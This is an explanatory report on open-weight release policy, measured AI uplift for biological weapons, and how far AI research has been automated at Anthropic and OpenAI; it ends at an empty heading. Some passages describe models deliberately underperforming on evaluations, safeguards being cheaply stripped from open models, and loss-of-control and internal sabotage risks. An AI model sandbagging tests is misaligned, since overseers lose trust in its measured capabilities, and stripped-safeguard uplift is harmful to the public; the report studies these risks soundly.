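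The essay's limit of 1.5 times is much lower than Anthropic's current threshold. On Anthropic's illustrative numbers, if algorithms improved 1.5 times as fast and nothing else changed, the year's effective scale-up would be about 16-fold (3 × 3^1.5), compared with 9-fold normally and 81-fold at the threshold. A developer that kept publishing weights until it reached Anthropic's threshold would go well past the essay's limit.

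This author also thinks, with less confidence, that publication probably becomes harmful at the upper biological threshold. The author is unsure whether campaigning against open releases is ever worthwhile, and guesses that companies and governments will mostly not want to publish such capable models anyway.

Researchers who study the loop have mostly recommended measures other than limits on publishing weights. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues with 21 others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* also cites an earlier paper by Davidson and Daniel Eth for the claim that automation would speed up dangerous capabilities. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer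 an acceleration, and prepare society for one. They also mention that the spread of AI technology could help preserve checks on power, which is a reason to favour open release. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided on whether such an acceleration is possible.

The security rules in the developers' frameworks indirectly support using the research automation threshold to limit open release. Google DeepMind, for example, assigns its third security level to a model that has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. But the frameworks also call for security against biological misuse, so they don't establish that research automation should take priority.

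### The case for judging each release by its marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues applied the idea of marginal risk to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). As Commey summarises it, they argued that the risk of an open model has to be measured against its substitutes. They also attributed both the benefits and the harms of open models to the fact that users can customise them and developers can barely monitor them. Shevlane and Dafoe had already raised the underlying question about AI research in general, asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders could absorb it and put a fix in place.

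1. A release adds only the harm that would not have happened without it. If an open model repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools, Tse and colleagues consider its net added risk minimal.

2. Capability thresholds don't measure this, since their fixed baselines ignore what others have already published. A model below the threshold could also add risk by being easier to use. When the AI company Thinking Machines was deciding whether to publish its Inkling models, it considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or to be customised, would make existing harmful abilities more accessible, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains.

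3. Withholding weights hurts defenders and researchers. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial hosted models. Those models refused because the material contained real attack code, Commey reports. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open model running on its own machines.

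4. One developer's restraint achieves little if others publish comparable models soon afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap in its 2025 evaluations had been six to ten months.

Crossing a threshold should not by itself stop publication. A developer should compare each model with what is already available, and publish the weights if the added benefits outweigh the added risk.

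The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone, since a developer could share them privately with vetted defenders.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous someone else could make it. The training made the model more capable, especially in biology, but on average it was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. The researchers concluded that release might add some new biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do.

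Comparing an open model with o3 can understate the risk of releasing it, however, because OpenAI could monitor people who used o3 and cut them off. An open model slightly worse than o3 could still be a large gain for someone who wanted no supervision. Thinking Machines chose a more suitable baseline for Inkling by comparing it with models that people could already download. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. It found no likely material increase in risk and published the weights. It expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier, where there would be fewer equally capable open models to compare them with.

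Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a run of small, acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single comparison detects. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and want developers to review the cumulative trend. The comparison also depends on good testing, and testing has mostly been poor. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their criteria for evaluating open weights, and most met none.

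Official guidance and company policy nevertheless consider marginal risk. The US standards agency NIST calls for considering it in draft guidance on misuse, and OpenAI uses it in its framework to account for what other developers do. The AI industry has made a related but looser argument in NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but rejects prohibition as the response. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, which joined later. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for harms that start small, but the first demonstrated harm in biology could be a pandemic.

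Some people who want to keep open models also support thresholds. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release, alongside better safeguards and more resilient societies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, combines both approaches. Under it, developers measure marginal risk, and models fall into release zones with "red lines" that suspend publication. The red lines are more cautious for open models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's other safeguards reduce some of the risk.

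Tse and colleagues include misuse and accidents in their list of risks but deliberately leave out loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission is consistent with Anthropic's and OpenAI's concern about sabotage inside the company, which can happen even if the company publishes nothing.

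But the absence of evidence is not very reassuring when such an event has hardly had a chance to occur. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, another online essay, argues that training meant to guard against loss of control offers little protection in an open model, because users can remove it. Z.AI also publishes the weights of its own GLM models, so it has an interest in the answer. The framework isn't entirely consistent on the point either. Its red lines come from an earlier framework and include loss of control. The areas it names for red lines do not include research automation.

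### Four questions that divide the views

The developers' precautions don't settle how real biological uplift is. If a novice with an open model stripped of its safeguards is barely more likely to succeed than one with a search engine, the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is far too high, and a limit at the lower threshold would sacrifice a lot for little protection. Guerra says the risk is very hard to test from end to end, because a model's advice is one small part of a long process.

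One released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached OpenAI's High level for research automation. If open models trail in research by the four to seven months that the AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks, an open model could match Astra between March and June 2027. A limit at the High level would therefore soon affect release decisions. A limit at OpenAI's Critical level might not affect them for years, or might do so abruptly if the loop that Chan and colleagues describe takes hold.

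Models may have crossed the biological threshold first because it was set lower, rather than because they progressed faster in biology. The order would still matter in practice, because a research limit would have no effect if a biological limit always applied first. A research limit could start to matter if developers learned to remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models. Thinking Machines suspects that much of this knowledge comes from particular documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data. Removing research ability would probably be harder, since it depends on the programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful.

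Whether the upstream claim holds for people who download a model depends on how much computing power they have. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer has enough to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. Someone with a few graphics processors could run hardly any, and would have little computing power left for experiments. The claim is more plausible for a large company or a state, but such an organisation may already have a comparable model.

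## How much help with biological weapons has been measured

The most direct way to measure biological uplift is to have novices attempt laboratory work, some with AI models and some without, and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The trial showed no clear benefit from the models, but it was too small to rule out a fairly large one. AI has helped people more in studies of written work, and the best models outscore experts on written tests. Much of the disagreement about biological risk is about how far these written results apply to laboratory work.

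### Novices in a laboratory

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

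Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received objectives but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed the three tasks at the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is 0.24 to 2.62).

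Hong and colleagues expected far more people to succeed, and planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also much too high. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Partial progress is more informative. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. In the later tasks, the AI group led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

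After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability that AI helped was 85.5%. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but this one uses far more of the data than a comparison based on the nine people who completed the core tasks.

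Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least.

The success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, since an attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials. But the study may underestimate how much AI would help, because participants had four hours of training in using it and could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, whereas an attacker could practise for months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

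The trial's models are also old now, the newest having come out in August 2025, fifteen months before GPT-6.2. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, still uses this trial as its randomised evidence on novices doing laboratory work. A similar trial with 2026 models would be more useful than another set of test scores.

### Experts and written protocols

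Written trials are cheaper and safer to run, and early ones found little uplift. Chan and colleagues recount in their biosecurity review that OpenAI's 100-person trial of GPT-4 found at most a mild improvement over the internet, which was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI.

Later models did better. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only 8 to 10 people. One group had basic internet resources, the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports a 2.53-fold improvement and says this result triggered the ASL-3 safeguards,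 but Anthropic's own explanation refers to several tests and says it could not settle whether the model required those safeguards. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A second series of trials concerns the upper biological threshold. Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus, and compared those who had Claude with those who had only the internet. Before the trial of Opus 4.5, it set two markers that would count as an important signal of rising capability: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The table gives the results Anthropic published with Opus 4.5. The control scores were calculated by dividing each assisted score by its uplift.

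| Model | Score with the model | Control group's score (implied) | Uplift | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The uplift of 1.97 is a ratio of scores for written protocols, so it does not mean that experts with Opus 4.5 were twice as likely to make the virus. Anthropic says that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and the average protocol written with Opus 4.5 had nearly six. Anthropic also warns that good written protocols may not lead to success in the lab.

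The uplift of 1.97 was just below the marker of 2, and would have reached it if the control group had averaged 0.334 rather than 0.339. A small trial can't reliably measure a difference of 0.005. If this one had nine people per group, like the acquisition trial, and individual scores typically varied by 0.15 around the average, chance alone would shift the control group's average by about 0.05 (0.15 divided by the square root of 9), ten times that difference. Results of 1.97 and 2.03 are therefore nearly the same as evidence about the model, even though they fall on opposite sides of the marker.

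The trials are also hard to compare because participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the extra time helped the control group as well. Anthropic sensibly compared each assisted group with its own control group, but the apparent rise in uplift from 1.82 to 1.97 is small enough that the change in conditions could explain it.

The next model, Opus 4.6, did worse. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives it an average of 6.6 critical failures, up from 5.6 for Opus 4.5 (first published by Anthropic as 5.8). Opus 4.6 was probably no worse at biology, since it cleared the lower bar on all six of Anthropic's computational biology tasks, where Opus 4.5 had cleared three, and scored higher on a test of unusual biological knowledge. The worse result more likely came from who happened to take part or how they used the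 model, and the earlier improvements may partly have the same explanation.

Mythos Preview then brought the average down to 4.3 failures, below the 4.5 that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5 as the marker of an important signal. According to the notes, however, no participant produced a complete protocol, and in a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

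Anthropic could reduce the noise by recruiting more people, but a larger trial would still underestimate uplift if the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when pushed to. A human trial may be less vulnerable than a set of standard questions because the model interacts with real people over several days, but experts asking for a dangerous protocol could still look a lot like a test.

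Anthropic also relies on expert opinion, which varies from expert to expert. One specialist who spent two days with Opus 4.5 judged some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats credible. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen specialists, who generally agreed that the model sped up research and covered a wide range of material, but that it did not consistently produce new biological insights. They also complained that it invented citations, was overconfident and could not tell good ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the upper threshold, but acknowledged that it might lower some barriers that normally take hands-on experience to overcome.

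### Test scores against experts

The test results are much clearer, at least about what models know. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, and the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. According to the online notes, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, more than two and a half times the expert score.

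Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on three of four tests of laboratory biology, falling short only on interpreting figures. On a test of unusual biological knowledge, Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%, while people with biology PhDs scored 14% on a sample of the questions. Anthropic doesn't use that test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it can't determine what score would indicate a real danger.

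Some of this knowledge does reach novices. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks on a computer. The laboratory estimate was 1.4-fold, but it measured task completion rather than accuracy, so the ratio between the two figures means little. Together they still suggest that novices gain much more from AI at a computer than at a laboratory bench.

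One reason is that experts wrote the test questions. A good question already contains the relevant details and the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues think this may explain part of the gap between the tests and their trial.

### Why both results can be right

Someone trying to produce a biological agent has to get through every stage, and advice helps with some stages more than others. Anterola and colleagues describe this structure in their model of cyberattacks, where the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage:

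P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of passing one stage, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones.

Consider an invented example with four stages. Two depend on knowledge, and a novice has a 0.5 chance of passing each. The other two depend on physical skill and equipment, and the chance is 0.05 for each. The chance of passing all four is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000625,

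or one in 1,600. Now suppose an AI model raises the knowledge stages to 0.9 and leaves the physical ones alone:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002,

or roughly one in 500. The model has made success 3.2 times as likely, but the novice still nearly always fails. Even perfect knowledge would only bring the chance to one in 400.

A laboratory trial would almost certainly miss this. With 77 people in each group, the expected number of successes is about 0.05 without AI and 0.16 with it, so most likely nobody in either group would succeed. A written test would detect the improved knowledge immediately.

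Whether one in 500 is worrying depends on how many people try. In the example, AI adds about one success for every 700 attempts, which would matter little if there were a serious attempt every few years but a great deal if there were hundreds of attempts.

History suggests that serious attempts are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Most people with the skills have no wish to use them this way. This record is less reassuring about people who have the motive but lack the skills, whom AI might help. Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND (2026) argue that AI is lowering motivational barriers as well as technical and operational ones,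 which would increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success, but nobody has measured that effect.

The laboratory trial did not separate knowledge from physical skill as neatly as this example does. AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which takes a lot of hands-on skill. Molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA, depended more on choosing the right sequences and materials. The models often gave wrong answers on this task, and novices who used them were no more likely to complete it. So part of what held back novices in 2025 was bad advice, which better models could correct. Opus 4.5 has since beaten the human baseline on a test of planning such work. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect from 2026 models, though how much larger is unknown.

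### Ways around the physical barriers

The multiplication also assumes that there is only one way through each stage. Anterola and colleagues allow for alternatives in their cyber model: if an attacker can get through a stage by either of two independent routes, with chances a and b, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

In the invented example, a second route with the same 0.05 chance of success would raise the chance of completing each physical stage to 0.0975. With the knowledge stages at 0.9, the overall chance of success would be about 0.0077, or one in 130. That is about 12 times the starting chance, even though each physical stage would still fail about 90% of the time.

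Laboratory automation could provide such a route by replacing some of the skill a novice lacks. In experiments connected with *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences in three laboratory checks. Chan and colleagues also describe BioMARS, a system that combines AI agents with a two-armed robot and carried out cell culture about as well as people working by hand.

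Trained researchers set up these demonstrations in well-equipped laboratories, so they are stronger evidence about what an organised group could do than about what a lone novice could do. A novice has no robot and may not be able to maintain one. Automation would weaken the physical barriers much more if outsiders could hire it cheaply and providers did not check what their customers were making.

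Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the physical barriers were never as high as the standard account implies, and that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If they are right, most novices in the laboratory trial failed because they had little at stake and only eight weeks. The trial can't rule this out. But examples of accurate guidance show only that models can provide it, and most trial participants with access to a model still failed.

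After the laboratory work, an attacker still has to plan and carry out the release. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway. It had hoped to kill far more but bungled the release. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand this operational stage less well than the laboratory work. Most tests concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen, so they could miss help with planning and logistics altogether.

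### What people can get from open models

Both the laboratory trial and Anthropic's acquisition trial gave participants models without the usual safeguards. The results are therefore a better guide to how much help someone could get from an equally capable open model than from ordinary use of Claude or ChatGPT.

In 2026, Guerra's team at RAND found that open models' safeguards were cheap to remove and that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable to those of frontier models". Guerra thinks many capable actors could obtain a model with these capabilities and its safeguards removed. She hopes developers can build tamper-resistant safeguards but doubts they will ever fully succeed.

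The RAND study shows that withholding the best closed models, or guarding them well, would not keep this level of knowledge from a determined person. It did not measure whether anyone came closer to making a weapon, and it does not show how useful that knowledge is without a laboratory.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users will never try to remove a safeguard, but that highly motivated attackers are still a concern. It adds that these attackers might study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so an open release could also undermine their safeguards.

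The developer of a hosted model has a chance of noticing misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. This is some evidence that people seek such help, but it doesn't show that they intended an attack or made any progress.

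Specialised biological software, which can predict how proteins fold or design new ones, also matters, especially for the upper threshold. Many of these tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The tools normally take expertise to use, but Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could manage the first steps, which might eventually let less specialised people use them. However, Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers confirmed that it worked.

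### Grounds for the developers' precautions

When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the company's tests supported the decision. They supported it as a precaution, because models outperformed many experts on tests of knowledge, people wrote better plans with the models' help, and there was no good evidence of what novices could do with that knowledge in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (2026) records that Google DeepMind also took precautions with Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached an alert level set below the company's main biological threshold.

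The laboratory trial that followed would not have justified removing the safeguards. Anthropic's lower threshold requires "significant" help, which the company does not quantify. If that means doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial's estimate of 1.4 times falls short, but the interval around it extends well past 2, and the models have improved since the trial.

It would be equally hard to show from these results that a model has crossed the threshold. The clearest gains are in written work, and the one large laboratory trial could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. OpenAI's statement in November 2026 that its new models meet the High biological threshold is firmer than this evidence alone justifies. OpenAI may have better evidence, or it may have decided to treat a model with these scores as High until someone shows otherwise.

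## How far AI research has been automated

By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and by October Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. AI had not taken over research at either Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's staff still had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks its agents completed successfully.

Developers have published figures for how much of the work AI does, how quickly it does particular tasks, and how fast the resulting models improve. AI's share of the work and its speed on those tasks have risen far more than the models' rate of improvement, but Anthropic's test of "double the rate of progress" depends on that rate.

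### The share of the work

Anthropic published a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

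Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, AI collaborated on roughly another two-thirds of the work, bringing the share at AL3 or above to more than 90%. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. A model reading a Slack thread could easily overrate an agent's contribution or miss corrections that people made elsewhere. An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too big for such errors to explain, but the 26% figure may still be quite inaccurate.

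Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development Claude drives are better evidence that staff delegate a lot than that AI can speed up the development of future models. Someone can hand over a quarter of their work and spend much of the time saved checking it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up that development.

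The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents that need help with a day's work can still save a lot of time, but they don't yet often do several days of research by themselves.

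OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. The claim that its agents do three days of work for each human day is based on this figure. That claim is a bit misleading because the figure measures how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday.

Some OpenAI researchers use AI agents far more than others. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the company's public prices, while the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Most of this output was for writing code, giving technical help and monitoring training runs. Very little was for high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

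### The speed of single tasks

AI has improved most at short, well-defined engineering tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make code for training an AI model run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

The numbers have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives an average speed-up of 68.5 times for that model on a language-model training task, and 69.6 times for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

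Much of that gain depends on how slow the starting code is. Anthropic added a harder version in which the model starts from already optimised code, and Opus 5 achieved a 14.2-fold speedup and Mythos 5 an 8.4-fold speedup. An AI company has presumably optimised its training code heavily, so a 69-fold speedup in an actual training run is unlikely.

Opus 5 beat the top human threshold on all but two of the research tasks in Anthropic's suite. It fell short on forecasting and on the complex tests for a new compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine), passing 80.9% of those tests against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic no longer uses the suite to argue that a model is below the research threshold, because nearly every result would now suggest the opposite.

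Models have also become better at reproducing other people's research. On CORE-Bench, where a model must replicate a published paper's results using the paper's code and data, Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

These tasks all have a clear measure of success, so a model can try something, check the score and try again. Research often lacks such a measure, and an example from biology suggests how much this might matter. Anthropic asked models to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a $10,000 budget and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5, which does about as well on most tests, delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, where it went silent for the last eight hours. It kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but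 a failure that large would have been hard to predict from test scores.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested AI research more directly. They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both agent-written papers. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors may be hard to please about their own questions. Still, the result fits Anthropic's report that month that AI was speeding up its staff's engineering much more than their research judgement.

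### The jump to Mythos Preview

Delegation and fast code don't guarantee that AI models improve faster. Anterola and colleagues measured whether improvement had sped up by comparing how many points a year Anthropic's models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after a given date.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a gain of 16 points, or in annual terms

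(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

For the earlier pace, they took the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

(138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year.

The ratio is 2.66, so Anthropic's models were improving more than two and a half times as fast as before.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold they propose for all developers, which is progress at five times the old pace for at least three months. They took the fivefold figure from OpenAI's Critical level and show that it can produce as much extra progress as Anthropic's doubling. Three months at five times the old pace produces 15 months of progress, a year more than usual, and a full year at double the pace also produces one extra year. But gaining that extra year in three months takes much more capable AI.

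By the same calculation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. The old pace would have added 6 points in those 134 days, but the actual gain was 16, and the extra 10 points would have taken about seven months at the old pace. If the new pace had continued for about 220 days in total, Anthropic would have gained the full extra year.

The ratio is only approximate, because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart and the scores themselves are uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of about four points either way for the later Mythos 5. Moving Mythos Preview's score by that much would put the ratio anywhere from 2.0 to 3.3.

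The choice of starting point matters even more. The online essay *Over eight months of progress in two* recounts how Anthropic made its own estimates by fitting a trend that changes slope at a chosen model. The estimates range from just under a doubling to more than a quadrupling.

| Estimate | Change measured from | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
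| Anterola and colleagues | Opus 4.5 | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Anterola and colleagues, without the three-month minimum | Opus 4.6 | 16.4 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Anthropic's fitted trend | Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic's fitted trend | Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two highest ratios rest mainly on one jump over two months, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A single unusually good model can produce a jump like that without any lasting change in pace. In July Opus 5 scored 162.1, barely above Mythos Preview. Measured from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, over 242 days, the pace comes to about 25.8 points a year, or 1.6 times the old trend. (Anthropic recalculates all the scores when it adds models, so the comparison between April and July is only approximate.)

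All these figures come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses internal benchmark results. Its scores can't be compared directly with those Epoch AI publishes. Using one company's version consistently is a reasonable way to track that company's progress, and Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the rate of improvement doesn't depend much on which benchmarks the index includes. But Anthropic chooses the benchmarks, and outsiders can't rerun the calculation.

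### How Anthropic attributed the speed-up

A ratio of 2.66 is below the fivefold bar but well above a doubling. If Anthropic's threshold depended on pace alone, Mythos Preview would have been a strong candidate for crossing it. But in July Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 had crossed it, because it did not see a *sustained* doubling that it could attribute to AI.

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave three reasons. The index showed no further acceleration after Mythos Preview. Its internal measures, which combine estimates of staff productivity with data on people's AI use and output, indicated a meaningful speed-up, but less than a doubling overall. Staff adoption of Opus 5 also did not suggest a sudden improvement in the model's research ability.

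This approach is sensible because models can also improve faster when a company buys more chips or hires more people. Timing is another reason for caution. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model's gains come from work done before the finished model is available to help. Mythos Preview therefore can't have caused most of its own jump, and any AI contribution must have come mainly from earlier models, which were weaker assistants.

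Outsiders had to take most of the argument on trust because Anthropic published only some of its internal measures, citing competition. It did not show how much of the jump came from extra computing power, which would have been the most useful thing to know. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the computing power used for training and experiments changed suddenly, and whether scores on AI research tasks began rising faster at the same time.

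Anthropic's other reason was that its models could not replace its research staff. The most important evidence was the staff's experience of using them. That experience has some value, but it is hard to turn into a reliable measurement, as an outside review of an earlier model had shown.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on Opus 4.6 having been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

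Most of its criticism concerned the survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result would have left considerable doubt.

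Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can bias the results in one direction. Employees could also tell from the survey's title that it was about the ASL-4 safety level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

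METR also found a more basic gap in the argument, which is that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could be much faster even while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's later test of pace covers that possibility, but the company's finding that models can't replace senior staff does little to exclude it.

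METR wrote this review under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted anything.

### METR's measurement in October 2026

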